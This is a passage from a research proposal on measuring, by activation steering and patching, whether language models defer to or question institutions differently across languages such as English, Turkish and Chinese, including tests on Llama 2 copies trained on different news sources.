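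$$r_\ell = \frac{p_\ell(\text{before answering}) - p_\ell(\text{questioning})}{p_\ell(\text{accepting}) - p_\ell(\text{questioning})}$$

This calculation gave 28 percent for English and 58 percent for Turkish in the invented example. To make all three quantities comparable, the researchers would take the activations for the two kinds of reply at their first few words. The table gives the predictions.

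| Explanation | Does the English direction steer the other language? | Resting points for invented institutions | Resting points for real institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared direction, different resting points | Yes | Different | Different |
| Separate directions | Weakly or not at all | No common scale | No common scale |
| Shared judgement, different content | Yes | The same | Different |

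The cosine between the two directions would help, but only in comparison with repeated runs in the same language.

The choice of scenarios also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026), models rated, in nine languages, how acceptable various acts were. The ratings differed more between languages when a scenario only implied an institution's failure than when it stated the failure outright. Scenarios in which the official may or may not be right should therefore be more likely to reveal a difference. In the ambiguous scenarios, models rated predatory officials more harshly in Danish and Japanese than in Hindi and Bengali. Japan's news has one of the lowest watchdog scores in the 37-country study, so this grouping fits the countries' levels of corruption better than their press cultures, though four languages are too few to be sure.

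A second experiment would test directly whether the difference lies in what the model associates with an institution's name. While the model processes a Turkish question about the health ministry, researchers would replace its activations at the ministry's name with those from the English version of the question. If the answer became as critical as the English one, those associations would explain the difference. If it stayed deferential, the difference would lie elsewhere, for instance in how the model describes any official in Turkish.

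Finding the difference would still not identify its cause, because newspapers, schoolbooks and sample replies could all move the same resting point. Researchers would have to take the same measurement in models whose training they control, and the three Llama 2 copies from Waight and colleagues' experiment are an obvious place to start. If scripted news teaches deference in general, the copy trained on it should have the highest resting point in Chinese, even for an invented water authority. If it teaches only praise of China's government, the three copies' resting points should differ for Chinese ministries but not for the water authority.
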